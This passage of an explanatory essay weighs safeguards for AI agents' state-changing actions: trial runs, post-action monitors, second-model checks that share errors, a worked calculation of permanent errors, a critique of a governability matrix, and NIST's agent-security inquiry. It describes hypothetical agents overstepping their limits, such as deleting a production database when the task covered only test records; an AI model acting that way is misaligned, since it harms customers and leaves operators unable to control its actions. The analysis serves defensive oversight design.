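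Many databases also allow a trial run, in which they carry out a deletion provisionally, report which rows it affected and then either confirm or cancel it. Software could cancel the deletion automatically if any of those rows belonged to a paying customer. But if a colleague still needs some of the old test records being deleted, the trial run may not reveal the mistake, because the call has the right database and permissions and affects a plausible number of rows.

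A check after the action can use simple facts too. The production database should hardly ever lose a million customer records in one minute, and a monitor can raise an alarm when it does. The monitor doesn't need information about whether an agent was involved. It would have a good chance of saving the data if the software also waited 48 hours before deleting records permanently. The delay alone is much less useful, since the software still deletes the records if nobody notices within that time.

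A second model is a weaker check when it makes the same mistake as the first. Ruddell asked three models from different companies which day 31 January is if 1 January is a Monday. The correct answer is Wednesday, but all three gave Tuesday. A calendar function would have given the right day.

Shared mistakes can make two models much more likely to be wrong together. Suppose each model is wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong in 1% of cases, which is 25 times as often.

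### From thirteen errors to one

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 state-changing actions, of which 20 are wrong, and a detector catches 34% of the wrong ones in time. The 34% is Ruddell's spike rate in sampled runs, and it serves only as an example because it isn't a measured recall. The number of wrong actions that get through is

20 × (1 − 0.34) = 13.2

If 90% of actions can be undone, and somebody notices every error in time to undo it, the number of permanent errors is

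13.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.3

Without the detector, 20 × 0.1 = 2 errors would be permanent, so in this example being able to undo actions helps far more than the detector. The result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Detector catches | Actions that can be undone | Errors noticed in time | Permanent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | | 20 |
| 34% | None | | 13.2 |
| 0% | 90% | All | 2 |
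| 34% | 90% | All | 1.3 |
| 34% | 90% | Half | 7.3 |
| 34% | 24% | All | 10.0 |

The last row uses the share of state-changing tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled restorable or reversible at an acceptable cost. An agent may use those tools much more often than the others, for example to edit files, so they could account for a far larger share of its actions. But an operator cannot assume that the share is 90%.

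The calculation also assumes that wrong actions are as easy to undo as right ones, that the detector works equally well on both kinds, and that undoing an action undoes all of its harm. A customer who can't find a booking for six hours has suffered some harm even if the data is later restored.

Errors also differ in cost. Suppose an error costs $50 in staff time if somebody undoes it and $10,000 if it is permanent. The 13.2 errors would cost $132,000 if none could be undone, and about $13,800 if 90% could be. A single leaked customer file could cost more than either total, and the average cost per error would not show that risk.

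Undo also reduces reviewers' work. Only 100 of the 1,000 actions are now irreversible, and on average 2 of those are wrong. At 20 seconds each, a person can examine all 100 in about 33 minutes. If the review stops half of the wrong actions, one permanent error remains on average, even without a detector.

### What this means for the governability matrix

In his governability matrix, Ruddell recommends automated monitoring for models whose errors can be detected and corrected, and considers human review unnecessary overhead for them. If errors can be detected but not corrected, he recommends human approval or blocking. If errors can be corrected but come without warning, he recommends external verification of consequential actions. If errors can be neither detected nor corrected, he recommends using a different model, verifying externally, or not letting the model act alone.

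The advice for models that give no warning of their errors is sound, but the advice for "governable" models is risky. If a governable model's detector missed 13 of 20 errors, an irreversible action would need an external check just as much as it would with a model that gives no warning.

The matrix also doesn't include the consequences of an error. The same model gets the same classification whether it looks up a record or deletes one. Ruddell warns against autonomous use where failure is irreversible, but treats this as a matter of sector, such as defence or infrastructure. An ordinary office agent can take both reversible and irreversible actions within a minute. It may therefore be acceptable to use an "ungovernable" model for drafts that somebody can discard, but unacceptable to give a "governable" one the production password.

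It would make more sense to choose safeguards based on the action than on the model's state. If software can restore the earlier state and an independent check will detect a problem in time, the operator can rely less on the model. If the action can't be undone, it needs narrow permissions and a check beforehand, whatever state the model is in. A good detector could then help decide which of the remaining tool calls a person examines first.

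### What came of the NIST inquiry

Ruddell submitted his proposal in response to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January under docket number NIST-2025-0035. NIST asked, among other things, how to constrain and monitor an agent's access, and said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. In February, before the comment deadline, NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

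*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reports that the inquiry received more than 80 substantive comments. Among the most frequent requests it lists are narrow permissions, credentials limited to a purpose, a layer of fixed rules, monitoring with rollback, and human oversight that varies with the risk. All of these can work without a warning from inside the model.

The direct product so far is *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards. The report doesn't set requirements for anyone who deploys an agent.

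On 16 October, NIST and two other US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents while organisations train or evaluate agents. They include narrow permissions, single-use infrastructure, and strict lists of permitted network connections, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices are voluntary and build on a May workshop, so the inquiry may not have prompted them.

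They may still matter for honest mistakes. The document defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits. Actions caused by an attacker's planted instructions don't count. An agent whose task covered only test records but that deleted a production database would probably fit the definition.
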